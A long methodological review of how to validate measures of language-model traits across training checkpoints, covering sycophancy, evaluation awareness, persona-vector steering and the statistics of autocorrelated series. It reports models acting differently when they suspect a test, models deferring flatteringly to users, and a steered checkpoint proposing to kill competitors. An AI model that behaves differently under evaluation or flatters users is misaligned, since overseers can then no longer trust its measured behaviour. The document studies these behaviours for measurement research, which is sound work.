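Huang and Cai also recorded activations on the same prompts, three-quarters of the way through each network's layers. They fitted a linear readout of these activations and added it to the prediction of the released model's map. The gain is how much adding the readout reduced the error, as a share of the error left when using the unpressured profile alone.

The largest gain in the main analysis was 0.26, from adding the activations of a sibling of Olmo 3 32B. Activations from the 7-billion-parameter siblings added at most 0.03. The base model's activations added 0.07 for the smaller Olmo 3 models and 0.17 to 0.18 for the larger ones. Those of a model's own DPO checkpoint added at most 0.02, because the checkpoint's behaviour already predicted nearly everything. In four of five released models, adding activations did not change the ranking of the sources, and the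 model's own post-training still ranked ahead of its siblings and base.

Part of these gains doesn't come from the lineage, because activations from eight unrelated models also helped to predict the maps. After Huang and Cai set aside the highest and lowest gains from these unrelated models, the largest remaining gain was between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on the released model. These gains probably reflect the content of the stories. The format of the conversation also matters. One sibling of Olmo 3 7B added nothing with the plain labels and 0.30 with the chat template. Huang and Cai also point out that a readout can find information in a network that the network never uses. Still, activations are worth including as a method because they can contain information about a later trait that behaviour doesn't yet show.

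Huang and Cai report other limits. Their test forces a choice between two words, and its results agree less well with written replies for some base models and intermediate stages. For the Think models, they read the verdict after an empty reasoning section, which isn't how people use those models. The 240 items in each set are all in English, and they are shorter and tidier than real conversations. Training data, objective and duration change together between stages, so the study can locate a change but can't identify which of the three caused it. The confidence intervals cover only variation between items, and a second training run of the same model might show the jump at a different point or not at all.

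### Evaluation awareness

Sycophancy appears early in some lineages, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested, develops differently. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, measured how often the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 mentions this possibility in its written reasoning. They gave every checkpoint the same 444 harmful or adversarial prompts, eight times each, and used a language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned a test.

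At the last of five pretraining checkpoints, only about 1.2% of the reasoning texts showed the trait. Over the same checkpoints, the share of replies that followed the required reasoning format rose from 0% to 68%. Pretraining greatly improved the model's ability to take the test but left the trait almost unchanged, so any correlation over those five checkpoints would mainly reflect how well the model followed the format.

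The rate was substantial throughout SFT, much lower at the single public DPO checkpoint, and rose again during RL. Over ten RL checkpoints it grew by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, the set with the most realistic prompts. The growth was uneven, but the rate rose and fell at roughly the same checkpoints across five sets of prompts, which suggests real changes in the model rather than noise. This stretch of RL is therefore one of the few places where trait variance is visible within a training stage. However, the five sets share a judge and a scoring rule, so their agreement is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability than to validity.

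Bharadwaj and Kirk also looked for a behavioural sign of the trait. For each question where the model's reasoning sometimes mentioned a test and sometimes didn't, they compared how often it refused in the two cases. The gap in refusal rates seemed to grow during RL, but it varied widely between checkpoints, and SFT had no clear effect on it. That noise would weaken a correlation between the two measures even if both reflect the same trait.

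The training data partly explain these changes. For 6,735 safety prompts that occur in both the SFT and DPO data, 21% of the SFT replies mentioned a test, compared with 8% of the preferred DPO replies and 1.6% of the rejected ones. SFT therefore trained the model directly on such remarks. The fall at DPO is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that it happened because even the preferred replies contained fewer of these remarks than the SFT data, but DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected replies, which should have pushed the rate up.

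### Self-reported traits before and after post-training

The questionnaire evidence comes from comparing models before and after post-training. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave two human questionnaires to six base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. One covers the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other covers self-regulation, or self-control in pursuing goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, under varied system prompts and sampling temperatures.

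The instruction-tuned models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not change significantly. Han and colleagues put the difference in openness at about 1.5 standard deviations, but this number is a coefficient from a logistic regression predicting whether a model is instruction-tuned. It measures a change in log-odds, so only the direction of the difference is safe to use.

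Answers also varied less after post-training on every trait except agreeableness. This could strengthen a correlation if repeated answers from one model became steadier, because error variance would fall and later checkpoints would make better subjects. If different models also became more alike, trait variance would fall too, which could weaken the correlation.

Han and colleagues then gave 12 instruction-tuned models behavioural tasks, including one on sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% had the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The base models took no behavioural tasks, so the study can't show whether behaviour shifted along with self-description. Running both the self-reports and the behavioural tasks on checkpoints between the base and instruction-tuned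 models would answer that.

### How much usable variance is left

A long series of checkpoints can contain very little trait variance. K2-Horizon's 53 checkpoints show no trend in capitulation, so most of the variation in their scores could be error. This makes them a poor sample for validating a measure of capitulation.

A series with one jump does better, but its variance depends on where the developers saved checkpoints. Suppose a trait has one level before a transition and another after it, with a distance d between them, and that a share p of the checkpoints comes after. The trait variance is then

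V_T = p(1 − p)d²

In a series of 40 checkpoints with a single jump of 0.35, the size of the one in Olmo 3 7B, the trait variance V_T is 0.031 if 20 checkpoints fall on each side of the jump. It is 0.006 if 38 fall before the jump and two after. For the same model, trait and pair of methods, each method with an independent error variance of 0.01, the expected correlation between the methods is about .75 in the first case and .37 in the second.

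The higher correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on a single contrast between the model before and after midtraining. Another 40 checkpoints would make the estimates of the two levels more precise but would not add a second transition. Anything else that changed at the same moment would correlate just as well with capitulation. At the start of midtraining, that could include answer length, instruction-following and familiarity with the conversation format.

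Transitions where traits move in opposite directions are more informative. At the DPO stage, evaluation awareness fell sharply in the larger Olmo 3 model, while all three sycophancy scores rose by two to four points in the smaller one. These models differ in size and post-training, so their results can't go into one matrix. If the same divergence appeared within one lineage, it would be a real test of a sycophancy questionnaire, which would pass if its scores followed the sycophancy tests and not the awareness score.

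## Do internal trait directions develop in step with behaviour?

A behavioural test has less in common with a reading of a network's activations than with a questionnaire, so agreement between activations and behaviour would be especially strong evidence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed internal directions for four traits through the training of Olmo 3 7B, then repeated the work on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. The traits were evil (seeking to harm or manipulate people), sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. The 17 Olmo 3 checkpoints run from 4.2 billion tokens to the finished base model at about 6.1 trillion, and most come from early in training.

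### How to extract a persona vector and test it

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, computed from the difference between text that shows a trait and text that does not. Chen and colleagues developed the method in 2025 for instruction-tuned models, which respond sycophantically when a system prompt tells them to. Base models don't reliably follow such instructions, so the researchers had them continue a short text about a character called Alex. For sycophancy, one version of the text says Alex has a compulsion to please everyone around him, and the other says he prides himself on intellectual honesty. The text then describes a situation, such as someone asking Alex whether a friend's business idea is brilliant, and the model writes what happens next. Each trait has 20 situations and five pairs of character descriptions, for 100 combinations.

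A second language model, the judge, scores every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep only continuations that show the intended character and make sense, with a threshold of 50 on both scores. For each one, they average the activations at one layer over the generated tokens. The persona vector v is the mean for the trait minus the mean for its opposite:

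v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

To find out whether the direction affects behaviour, they add it to the activations while the model writes, which is known as steering:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v/‖v‖ is the persona vector scaled to length one, μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. For three of the four traits in Olmo 3, c was 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. Activation lengths change a lot during pretraining, so without μ the same c could have a strong effect at one checkpoint and a weak effect at another.

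The test uses 20 new situations with no description of Alex's character, and the model continues each one ten times. The steering effect is the judge's average trait score with steering minus the average without it. For example, after 21 billion tokens of training, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by producing things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them.

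Random directions of the same length and vectors computed after shuffling the labels had almost no effect. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large, so the result doesn't come from disturbing the network in an arbitrary direction. But a discriminant comparison would also have to test whether the sycophancy vector makes a model more polite, for instance, and neither control tests this.

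### Pass rate, steering effect and direction

Moskvoretskii and colleagues track three quantities. The pass rate is the share of continuations that show the trait when the prompt describes a character who has it. It measures ability, since a model that never flatters anyone may still write a convincing flatterer on request. The steering effect measures how far the extracted vector can change the model's writing. The cosine similarity compares a checkpoint's vector with the one from the end of base training, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

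None of these is a measure of how sycophantic a checkpoint is without steering. The unsteered trait score comes closest, but the study uses it only as a baseline to subtract. A convergent correlation would need two trait scores for each checkpoint, one from behaviour and one from activations.

### Early directions with unsteady effects

After 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining, the model's continuations were too incoherent to use. At 8.4 billion, they were still incoherent or did not show the trait. By 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.22% of pretraining, the researchers could extract vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness, and all three steered the model to a statistically significant degree. The directions may have existed earlier, because the method can't find them until the model writes coherently. Humour took longer and stayed weak throughout pretraining.

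The table gives the steering effect at some of the checkpoints, in points on the judge's 100-point scale. Each vector comes from the checkpoint it steers.

| Checkpoint | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.6B tokens | 9.7 | 12.1 | 16.9 | – |
| 29.4B | 20.4 | 17.5 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| 210B | 17.8 | 7.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| 415B | 15.6 | 42.5 | 27.1 | 4.7 |
| 2.97T | 17.6 | 13.6 | 25.4 | 8.2 |
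| 5.93T (end of pretraining) | 19.0 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 8.9 |
| 6.08T (finished base model) | 16.5 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 5.3 |
| SFT | 32.3 | 41.5 | 2.5 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 17.2 | 26.1 | 17.8 | 11.0 |
| Instruct | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 8.6 |

The paper says evil levels off by about 12 billion tokens, but its effect doubled after that, so 29 billion is a better estimate of when it levels off. For sycophancy, the effect rose from 7.2 to 42.5 points between 210 and 415 billion tokens, but had fallen to 13.6 by 2.97 trillion. A trait is unlikely to change that erratically, and with only 20 test situations, much of the change is probably noise.

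Pass rates generally rose during pretraining, but the steering effect did not appear to rise with them. Vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints. Moskvoretskii and colleagues base this on a graph and do not report a correlation coefficient. Their tables can be used to calculate the rank correlation between the steering effect and a checkpoint's place in training, which is not in the paper. Over the 15 base-model checkpoints with a usable vector, it is .05 for evil, .49 for sycophancy and .82 for impoliteness. If pass rates rose fairly steadily for every trait, the steering effect was almost unrelated to them for evil but closely related for impoliteness.

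The researchers suspect that the steering effect for evil, sycophancy and humour jumped at SFT because trait directions are easier to extract from an instruction-tuned model. If so, the effect partly measures how well the extraction worked, which is a flaw in a trait measure.

### Early vectors in the finished model

The researchers also used vectors from the base-model checkpoints to steer the final Instruct model. They conclude that pretraining forms the directions and that post-training changes how strongly the model expresses them but does not replace them. The evidence is strongest for sycophancy, where the vector from the checkpoint at 12.6 billion tokens raised the Instruct model's score by 4.7 points, compared with 7.1 for the vector from the finished base model.

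For evil, the corresponding figures are 0.09 and 11.3 points. The 0.09-point change is statistically significant but too small to notice. Impoliteness vectors had no significant effect on the Instruct model until about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining.

Steering a vector's own checkpoint and steering the Instruct model are two methods of testing the same vector, so the published numbers are enough for a small multitrait-multimethod matrix. The rank correlations below are also not in the paper, and they use the same 15 checkpoints.

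| | Evil, own checkpoint | Sycophantic, own checkpoint | Evil, Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic, own checkpoint | −.23 | | |
| Evil, Instruct | .34 | .15 | |
| Sycophantic, Instruct | .16 | .15 | .50 |

The convergent correlations are .34 for evil and .15 for sycophancy. The sycophancy correlation is no higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method. The highest correlation in the table, .50, is between different traits tested on the same model. It probably reflects training progress, because vectors from later checkpoints tended to steer the Instruct model more strongly for both traits.

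With 15 checkpoints, the margin of error would be about ±.5 even if the checkpoints were independent, so the table is inconclusive. This was an easy test of agreement, though, because both methods use the same vectors, judge and way of steering, which places them near the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum. Even so, the steering effects show little agreement.

### A direction that keeps turning

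The earliest vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the final ones. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so 0.3 is far above chance, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. The similarity then rises steadily, with the largest changes early on. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* overstates the continuity when it describes the sycophancy direction as inherited unchanged by the post-trained model.

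Some of the early difference may be noise. When fewer continuations pass the filter, the vector is computed from averages over fewer samples, so it is noisier and will have a lower cosine similarity to the final one. Pass rate and similarity could then rise together only because more samples pass, so a correlation between them would be weak evidence that they measure the same trait.

The content of the continuations also changed. A judge model sorted the evil continuations by motive, using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's scheme: harm as a means to an end, wounded pride, idealism, and sadism, or pleasure in cruelty. Sadism became more common during pretraining in both Olmo 3 and Apertus. For sycophancy, the researchers looked at emotional validation, acceptance of a doubtful premise, and indirectness (not addressing a problematic view openly). Indirectness declined in Olmo 3 but not in Apertus.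 Vectors with the same name can therefore come from different kinds of text, which is a problem for measurement invariance.

The Apertus results support the general finding but can't confirm the early onset, because the first public checkpoint is at 210 billion tokens, already 1.4% of the way through pretraining. In the series for evil, the researchers also used a steering strength of 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 afterwards, and the effect rose from 14.5 to 32.9 points when the strength changed. Anyone correlating this series with behaviour would have to treat the two parts separately.

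### Three formats for one trait

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared three ways of getting the model to produce a trait, but only for evil. In the description format, the text describes what Alex is like. In the other two, the model sees examples of the trait and then writes Alex's next line in a conversation (dialogue) or continues a story (narration). Evil was easiest to extract with descriptions, where 72% of the generated pairs passed the filter, compared with 28% for narration and 14% for dialogue.

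Vectors from all three formats could steer the model, but the cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5. When a model from another company replaced the judge, vectors for the same trait had similarities of at least 0.93. So the direction depends much more on the kind of text used to extract it than on which model does the scoring.

In Olmo 3, the test format affected the result more than the extraction format did. Averaged over the three vectors, steering added about 22 points in dialogues, 9 after descriptions and 5 in stories. In Apertus, each vector was the most effective one in its own format. The dialogue vector scored 18.6 in dialogues but only 5.3 in stories, where the narration vector scored 21.3. What looks like a single internal measure therefore contains method variance. With only one trait, the results can't show whether evil vectors from different formats resemble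 each other more than they resemble vectors for another trait, such as impoliteness.

### Comparisons with behaviour

Other studies have measured the behaviour of Olmo 3 7B, so a rough comparison is possible. Between SFT and the final Instruct model, the steering effect for sycophancy fell from 41.5 points to 20.1, while all three behavioural scores in *Don't Blame The Preferences* rose by between 3 and 14 points. Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret the drop at DPO as suppression of the trait, but the behavioural tests show no sign of suppression. The two results can both be right, because the steering effect measures how much steering changes the model, and a model can become harder to steer without becoming less sycophantic.

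It is also unclear which behaviour the direction should match. The base models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* already followed a professor's claim in the prompt more than an unreliable source's, which the paper calls consistent with the early persona vectors. But the paper tested no intermediate pretraining checkpoints, so it can't show whether the behaviour and the direction appeared at the same time. The tendency to give up an answer in conversation arose mostly in post-training, long after the direction appeared.

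*Don't Blame The Preferences* has both behavioural scores and an internal direction, but it extracts the direction only from base and final models and mainly uses it to score training data. Each prompt used to extract the direction contains a user's opinion and a multiple-choice question, followed by either the answer that agrees with the user or the one that doesn't. The two versions differ only in the last letter, and the direction is the average difference in activations at that letter over 450 questions.

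Adding this direction raised the judged sycophancy of open-ended replies by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in Olmo 3 (standard error 3.4). Strong steering also made models answer "Agree" when agreeing with the user required answering "Disagree". The direction therefore contains some general preference for the word "Agree", similar to some people's habit of ticking "agree" on every item of a questionnaire. A questionnaire made up of agree-or-disagree items could correlate with the direction for this reason alone.

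To get an internal score for a checkpoint's level of a trait, researchers can project its activations onto a persona vector:

s = h̄ · v/‖v‖

Here h̄ is the average activation over a reply, and the projection s is how far h̄ extends in the direction of the trait. An unreviewed student project compared the projection with a judge's rating while training a 7-billion-parameter chat model with RL. The reward penalised replies that the judge rated as deferring to a user's wrong answer. In two runs with different random seeds, the judge's rating fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100, while the projection rose slightly, by about a tenth of its standard deviation across prompts. When the student added the projection to the penalty, the projection fell sharply but the judge's rating hardly changed.

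These effects are small and come from one model and one task. As a check, the project also ran the trained model's replies through the original model. In one of the two runs with only the judge's penalty, the projection rose by almost the same amount, so the rise came from what the trained model wrote rather than from a change in how it processed text. A projection computed from a model's own replies depends on the same text that the judge reads, so unusual wording could affect both scores. Giving every checkpoint the same fixed text to read would remove that source of shared error.

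## How many independent observations do neighbouring checkpoints provide?

A margin of error of ±.5 for 15 checkpoints is too small, because it is calculated as if every checkpoint were an independent observation. Pythia's evenly spaced checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the training run. The weights change little in that time, so two neighbouring checkpoints respond similarly to most prompts and get similar scores on most tests. Testing both provides less information than testing two unrelated models, and the loss can be very large when estimating a correlation.

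### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with itself at an earlier point. For Pythia's 143 evenly spaced checkpoints, a researcher can pair each score with the previous one, which gives 142 pairs, and correlate the two columns. The simplest model of such a series is a first-order autoregression:

x_t = a·x_(t−1) + e_t

Here x_t is the score at checkpoint t minus its long-run average, a is the autocorrelation, and e_t is a new random disturbance. With a = 0.95, a score 10 points above average is expected to be 9.5 points above after one checkpoint and about 6 points above after ten.

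Suppose two methods produce series like this that have nothing to do with each other. Each will spend long stretches above or below its average. If both happen to be high at the same time, 20 checkpoints in a row may seem to show agreement, although there was only one coincidence. The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the dependent ones at hand. For two first-order series with autocorrelations a and b, an approximation usually credited to the statistician M. S. Bartlett is

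n_eff = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, take an equivalent formula from a 1954 book by Maurice Kendall. It gives the variance of the sample correlation between two unrelated series as 1/n_eff, so about 95% of such correlations should fall within ±1.96/√n_eff. The table applies this to Pythia's 143 checkpoints.

| Autocorrelation of both series | Effective sample size | 95% range if the true correlation is zero |
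| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 143 | ±.16 |
| .5 | 86 | ±.21 |
| .8 | 31 | ±.35 |
| .9 | 15 | ±.51 |
| .95 | 7 | ±.74 |
| .98 | 3 | beyond ±1 |

At an autocorrelation of .5, the dependence between checkpoints matters little. At .95, the 143 checkpoints provide about as much information as seven independent models, and a correlation of .7 between a questionnaire and a behavioural test could easily arise by chance. Small errors in estimating the autocorrelation matter a lot when it is this high, and estimates from short series tend to be too low.

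The last row has an impossible range because the approximation breaks down when the effective sample is that small. Granger and Newbold note that if the variance of a correlation exceeds one third, its distribution cannot have a single peak at zero. With 20 observations, the variance exceeds one third when both autocorrelations are above .86. At .9, the average squared correlation between two unrelated series is .47, so correlations around ±.7 are typical.

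Since the formula uses the product ab, one series with low autocorrelation is enough to keep the effective sample large. This looks like good news for noisy tests, but noise can also hide the dependence. Suppose that half the variance of each score is measurement error, and the other half comes from something that persists with an autocorrelation of .95. The scores themselves then have an autocorrelation of only .475, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 90. The right answer is about 25, because the persistent half stays correlated over dozens of checkpoints. A more general formula includes the autocorrelations a_k and b_k at every distance k:

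n_eff = n/(1 + 2Σ a_k b_k)

A researcher should check the autocorrelation at several distances, not only between neighbouring checkpoints. Autocorrelation can also differ between measures of the same checkpoints. In Huang and Cai's study, for example, neighbouring pretraining checkpoints with similar average capitulation often yielded on different accounts.

### More checkpoints from the same run

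Saving checkpoints more often doesn't solve the problem. If scores 1,000 steps apart have an autocorrelation of .95, the autocorrelation at 500 steps should be about .975, the square root of .95. Saving every 500 steps would give 286 checkpoints instead of 143, but the effective sample size would still be 7.3.

A researcher could test just every tenth Pythia checkpoint and lose only about a tenth of the information about the correlation. The resulting series of 14 checkpoints has an autocorrelation of about .60 and an effective sample size of 6.6. Granger and Newbold make the same point about smooth economic series, where an extra observation adds very little because it is highly correlated with the one before.

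The extra checkpoints help average out measurement error, but for a slow-moving trait they mostly measure the same few rises and falls more precisely. A longer stretch of training in which the trait keeps changing would add information, as would another training run, although related runs are not fully independent of each other either.

### Scores that never return to an average

The formula requires series that keep returning to a stable average. Many scores along a training run don't, because a model that has learned to follow a conversation rarely loses that ability. A random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, is the standard example of a series with no stable average. Its autocorrelation parameter is 1, so the formula doesn't apply, and the effective sample size of zero that it gives is not meaningful.

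Statisticians have known about the resulting correlations for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, reported a correlation of .95 between the share of English marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate from 1866 to 1911. With 46 independent observations and a true correlation of zero, the standard error would be about .15, so the result was more than six standard errors from zero. Yule still thought the correlation was meaningless. The standard error is valid only if successive observations are independent, and these were not, because both series tended to fall throughout the period.

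He illustrated the problem with two sine curves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle their correlation is zero. Over a very short interval both are nearly straight lines, so the correlation is close to +1 if they move in the same direction and −1 if they move in opposite directions. If an observer sees only a tenth of the cycle, starting at a random point, the most likely correlations are those furthest from the true value of zero. A pretraining run could be such an interval. If one score rises through most of the run and another falls, they will correlate strongly, and nobody can look at a longer stretch of training to find out whether the relation would last.

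Granger and Newbold simulated pairs of independent random walks with 50 observations each. A standard test at the 5% level should find a relation between unrelated series in about 5% of cases, but it found one in 76%. They calculated that significance for these series would require a t-value of 11.2 instead of the usual value of about 2. They also tried random walks with independent noise added at every step, which is closer to a drifting trait measured with some error. The significance test still found a relation in 64% of cases.

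In 2017, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner derived the exact variance of the correlation between two independent random walks (*Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*). It approaches .24 as the walks get longer, a standard deviation of nearly .5. When they simulated walks of 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations lay between −.83 and .83. With 10,000 independent observations, that range would be about ±.02. A variance of .24 is roughly what four independent observations would give, however many steps the walks have.

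The spread does not shrink as the walks get longer, because a long random walk is statistically the same as a short one on a larger scale. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) states that for any two paths that scale this way, the distribution of the correlation stays constant as the observation period grows. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) describes how the correlation instead settles around zero for series that return to an average. Standard significance tests make the problem worse because they treat every observation as new information. According to course material from Reed College, the t-value for two unrelated random walks grows without limit as the series gets longer, so more data make the false result look more certain.

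Other correlation coefficients don't avoid the problem. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) deals with rank correlations, which many researchers prefer when scores have no natural scale. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) finds the same problem with distance correlation, which can detect relations of any shape and is zero in a population only if the two variables are independent. In one simulation it discusses, 1,000 pairs of independent 500-step walks produced substantial distance correlations.

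Over one training run, a checkpoint score can wander much like a random walk, even though a probability must stay between 0 and 1 and most training changes are not random steps. A score that makes one lasting jump also never returns to its earlier level. When a score has moved in one direction for most of training, that movement cannot count as several independent observations, however the effective sample size is calculated. Capability growth can also drive two scores in the same direction, but nonsense correlations arise even without a common cause.

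Subtracting a fitted straight line from each series works if the scores follow a line with independent errors, but a line often fits a random walk quite well by accident. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (1988) analyses the mistake of treating a random walk as a trend and finds that standard F tests are poor at distinguishing the two. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which measures autocorrelation in a model's residuals, is more useful. It is near 2 if neighbouring residuals are uncorrelated and near 0 if they have a strong positive correlation. It averaged .32 in Granger and Newbold's regressions between two random walks.

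### Noise around the trend

Score curves are rarely smooth. A model can do noticeably worse at one checkpoint than at the previous one and recover at the next. These fluctuations can be nearly independent between neighbouring checkpoints, even when the slow trend is highly dependent.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied such fluctuations in capability benchmarks. Across the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the science test ARC Challenge ranged over 1.7 percentage points. To compare this with other sources of variation, they trained 20 models of this size, ten with different random seeds for the initial weights and ten with different orders of the training data. They defined noise as the standard deviation of the scores at the last few checkpoints, divided by their mean.

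Across benchmarks, this noise was closely related to the variation between seeds (R² = .82), the variation between data orders (.86) and the step-to-step variation over the whole run (.95), where R² is the share of variance that a fitted line explains. A benchmark with unstable scores at the end of one run therefore also tends to give different results when someone trains the model again. This is useful because 20 training runs take far more compute than a few extra tests at the end of one.

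These R² values compare the amount of noise in different benchmarks, so they can be high whether or not neighbouring checkpoints are independent. Heineman and colleagues assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed when they choose how many checkpoints to use for estimating noise. They check their choice by drawing random subsets from 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, but random subsets ignore the order of the checkpoints and so can't reveal autocorrelation. A subset of 20 also contains two-thirds of the checkpoints it is compared with.

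The check suggests a problem with the other assumption. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU, random subsets of five checkpoints gave a noise estimate within one standard deviation of the value from all 30 in 83% of cases, compared with 100% on nearly all other single benchmarks. A single outlier among the 30 would explain this, since five random checkpoints leave it out 83% of the time. Such an outlier could also dominate a correlation between two trait measures, so it helps to plot the scores before correlating them.

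Fluctuations can come from the weights or from the test. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) call these parameter instability and evaluation instability in *MaP*. Repeating the test on the same checkpoint with new samples will change the score if the test is the source, whereas fluctuations from the weights reflect a real difference in the model's behaviour at that checkpoint. Heineman and colleagues found more noise in a benchmark of about 30,000 questions than in a 300-question subset of an easier science test. The choice of questions hardly affects the score on a benchmark that large, so much of the fluctuation probably came from the weights.

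Measurement error lowers the correlation between two methods, but a brief real change in the trait should show up in both. If a model becomes slightly more sycophantic at step 80,000 and less so again at step 81,000, a good questionnaire and a good behavioural test would both record it. A run with many such fluctuations could therefore provide much more independent evidence than its slow trend does, provided the fluctuations are large enough to measure. A simple check is whether the two halves of each test deviate from the trend at the same checkpoints.

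The choice of score also affects the noise. Heineman and colleagues compared accuracy with the probability the model gives the correct answer, expressed as bits per byte of text. For each score, they divided the spread between models by the noise between checkpoints. Switching from accuracy to bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on the mathematics test GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming test MBPP. None of their 30 benchmarks measured a trait like sycophancy, but the result favours methods such as Huang and Cai's, which use the probability of each verdict instead of counting flips.

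### Correlating changes instead of levels

Differencing replaces each score by its change since the previous checkpoint:

d_t = x_t − x_(t−1)

For a random walk, the changes are the independent steps, so the usual significance test for a correlation works on them. When Granger and Newbold correlated the changes instead of the levels, the share of false results fell from 76% to 8%. With added noise, false results remained about twice as common as they should be, because the noise at one checkpoint affects two successive changes in opposite directions. Using changes also turns a steady upward trend into a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation.

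Granger and Newbold give an extreme example from economics, a regression of British consumption on spending and the money supply from 1947 to 1962. The corrected R² was .99 in levels and −.03 in changes. They recommend differencing highly autocorrelated series, though not as a universal rule, and suggest analysing both levels and changes.

The cost is that differencing removes much of the trait along with the trend. Suppose a score has a variance of 1 and a reliability of .9, so that .9 of its variance is real and .1 is error. Suppose also that neighbouring scores correlate at .85 and that their errors are independent. The variance of the change is then 1 + 1 − 2(.85), or .30. The errors of the two scores contribute .1 each, so only .10 of the .30 is real change. The reliability of the change is .10/.30, or .33. In general, for a score with reliability R and a correlation of r between neighbours,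 it is

R_d = (R − r)/(1 − r)

If two methods have these properties and measure exactly the same trait, their levels will correlate at .90 but their changes at only .33. A low correlation between changes is therefore weak evidence against a questionnaire unless the researcher knows how reliable the changes are, but it can still strongly support the questionnaire. With 142 changes from Pythia, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond about ±.18, so .33 would be a clear result. For the levels, if the trait follows a first-order autoregression, the effective sample would be about ten, and chance could produce correlations up to about ±.62. The test of changes is therefore slightly stronger in this example, even though its correlation is much lower. If neighbouring scores correlated at .89 instead of .85, the reliability of the changes would fall to .09 and the test would be nearly useless.

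Changes over longer intervals are more reliable. In the same example, changes over 10,000 steps would have a reliability of about .80, but there would be only 14 of them, so the chance range would be about ±.52. Longer intervals also allow for methods that respond at slightly different times. In Olmo 3 7B's midtraining, for example, capitulation to a bare challenge rose slightly later than capitulation to a stated opinion. This delay would appear as disagreement between the methods in changes over 2,000 steps, but not over 10,000.

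Differencing also shows how much a correlation depends on one event. In the earlier example of 40 checkpoints with a single jump halfway through, the levels correlated at about .75. After differencing, 38 of the 39 changes contain only error, and the expected correlation falls to .13, although the two methods agree about the jump as well as before.

### Merging neighbouring checkpoints

Instead of averaging scores, Wang and colleagues average the weights of the last N checkpoints and test the resulting model:

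θ̂_T = (θ_T + θ_(T−1) + … + θ_(T−N+1))/N

Here θ_T stands for all the weights at checkpoint T. If each checkpoint's weights are a point on a smooth path plus independent noise, merging N checkpoints divides the noise variance by N. The merged model is used only for testing, and training continues from the original weights.

Wang and colleagues measured stability with Kendall's τ, here the rank correlation between checkpoints' scores and their order in training. It is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before. Merging four checkpoints raised τ on 13 of 14 benchmarks. On the reading test RACE it rose from .24 to .75, while on MMLU it fell from .25 to .20. Developers want a steadily rising progress curve because random dips can hide whether training is going well.

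Merging checkpoints produces smoother curves, but it also makes neighbouring observations less independent, which is a problem when correlating two methods. With N = 4, successive merged models share three of their four checkpoints, so the noise in their weights correlates at .75 even if the original noise was independent. If two unrelated scores consisted only of noise smoothed in this way, a series of 143 observations would have an effective sample size of about 52. The real dependence will usually be higher, because merging removes much of the fluctuation around the slow trend but keeps the trend itself. Two scores that both rise during training will therefore correlate more strongly, whether or not they measure the same trait.

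Merging separate groups of four checkpoints avoids the overlap but leaves only 35 merged models from Pythia's 143. It also removes brief real changes in the trait, which may be the most independent evidence in the training run. When the noise comes from the test, asking more questions or sampling more replies at each checkpoint will reduce it without erasing those changes.

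## Can growing capability make two methods agree?

Two methods can correlate across the checkpoints of a training run because both depend on the model's growing capability, even if they measure different traits. Models get better at understanding text throughout pretraining, and every method of measuring a trait depends on that ability in some way. A checkpoint that doesn't understand a questionnaire item picks a number for irrelevant reasons, such as how common the number is in its training text. A checkpoint can't defer to a user's opinion in a behavioural test of sycophancy unless it can work out what the opinion is. A projection onto a persona vector means little until the activations distinguish flattering text from honest text.

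Suppose a checkpoint understands a share u of the prompts in a test and guesses on the rest. Its score is then

score = u·s + (1 − u)·g

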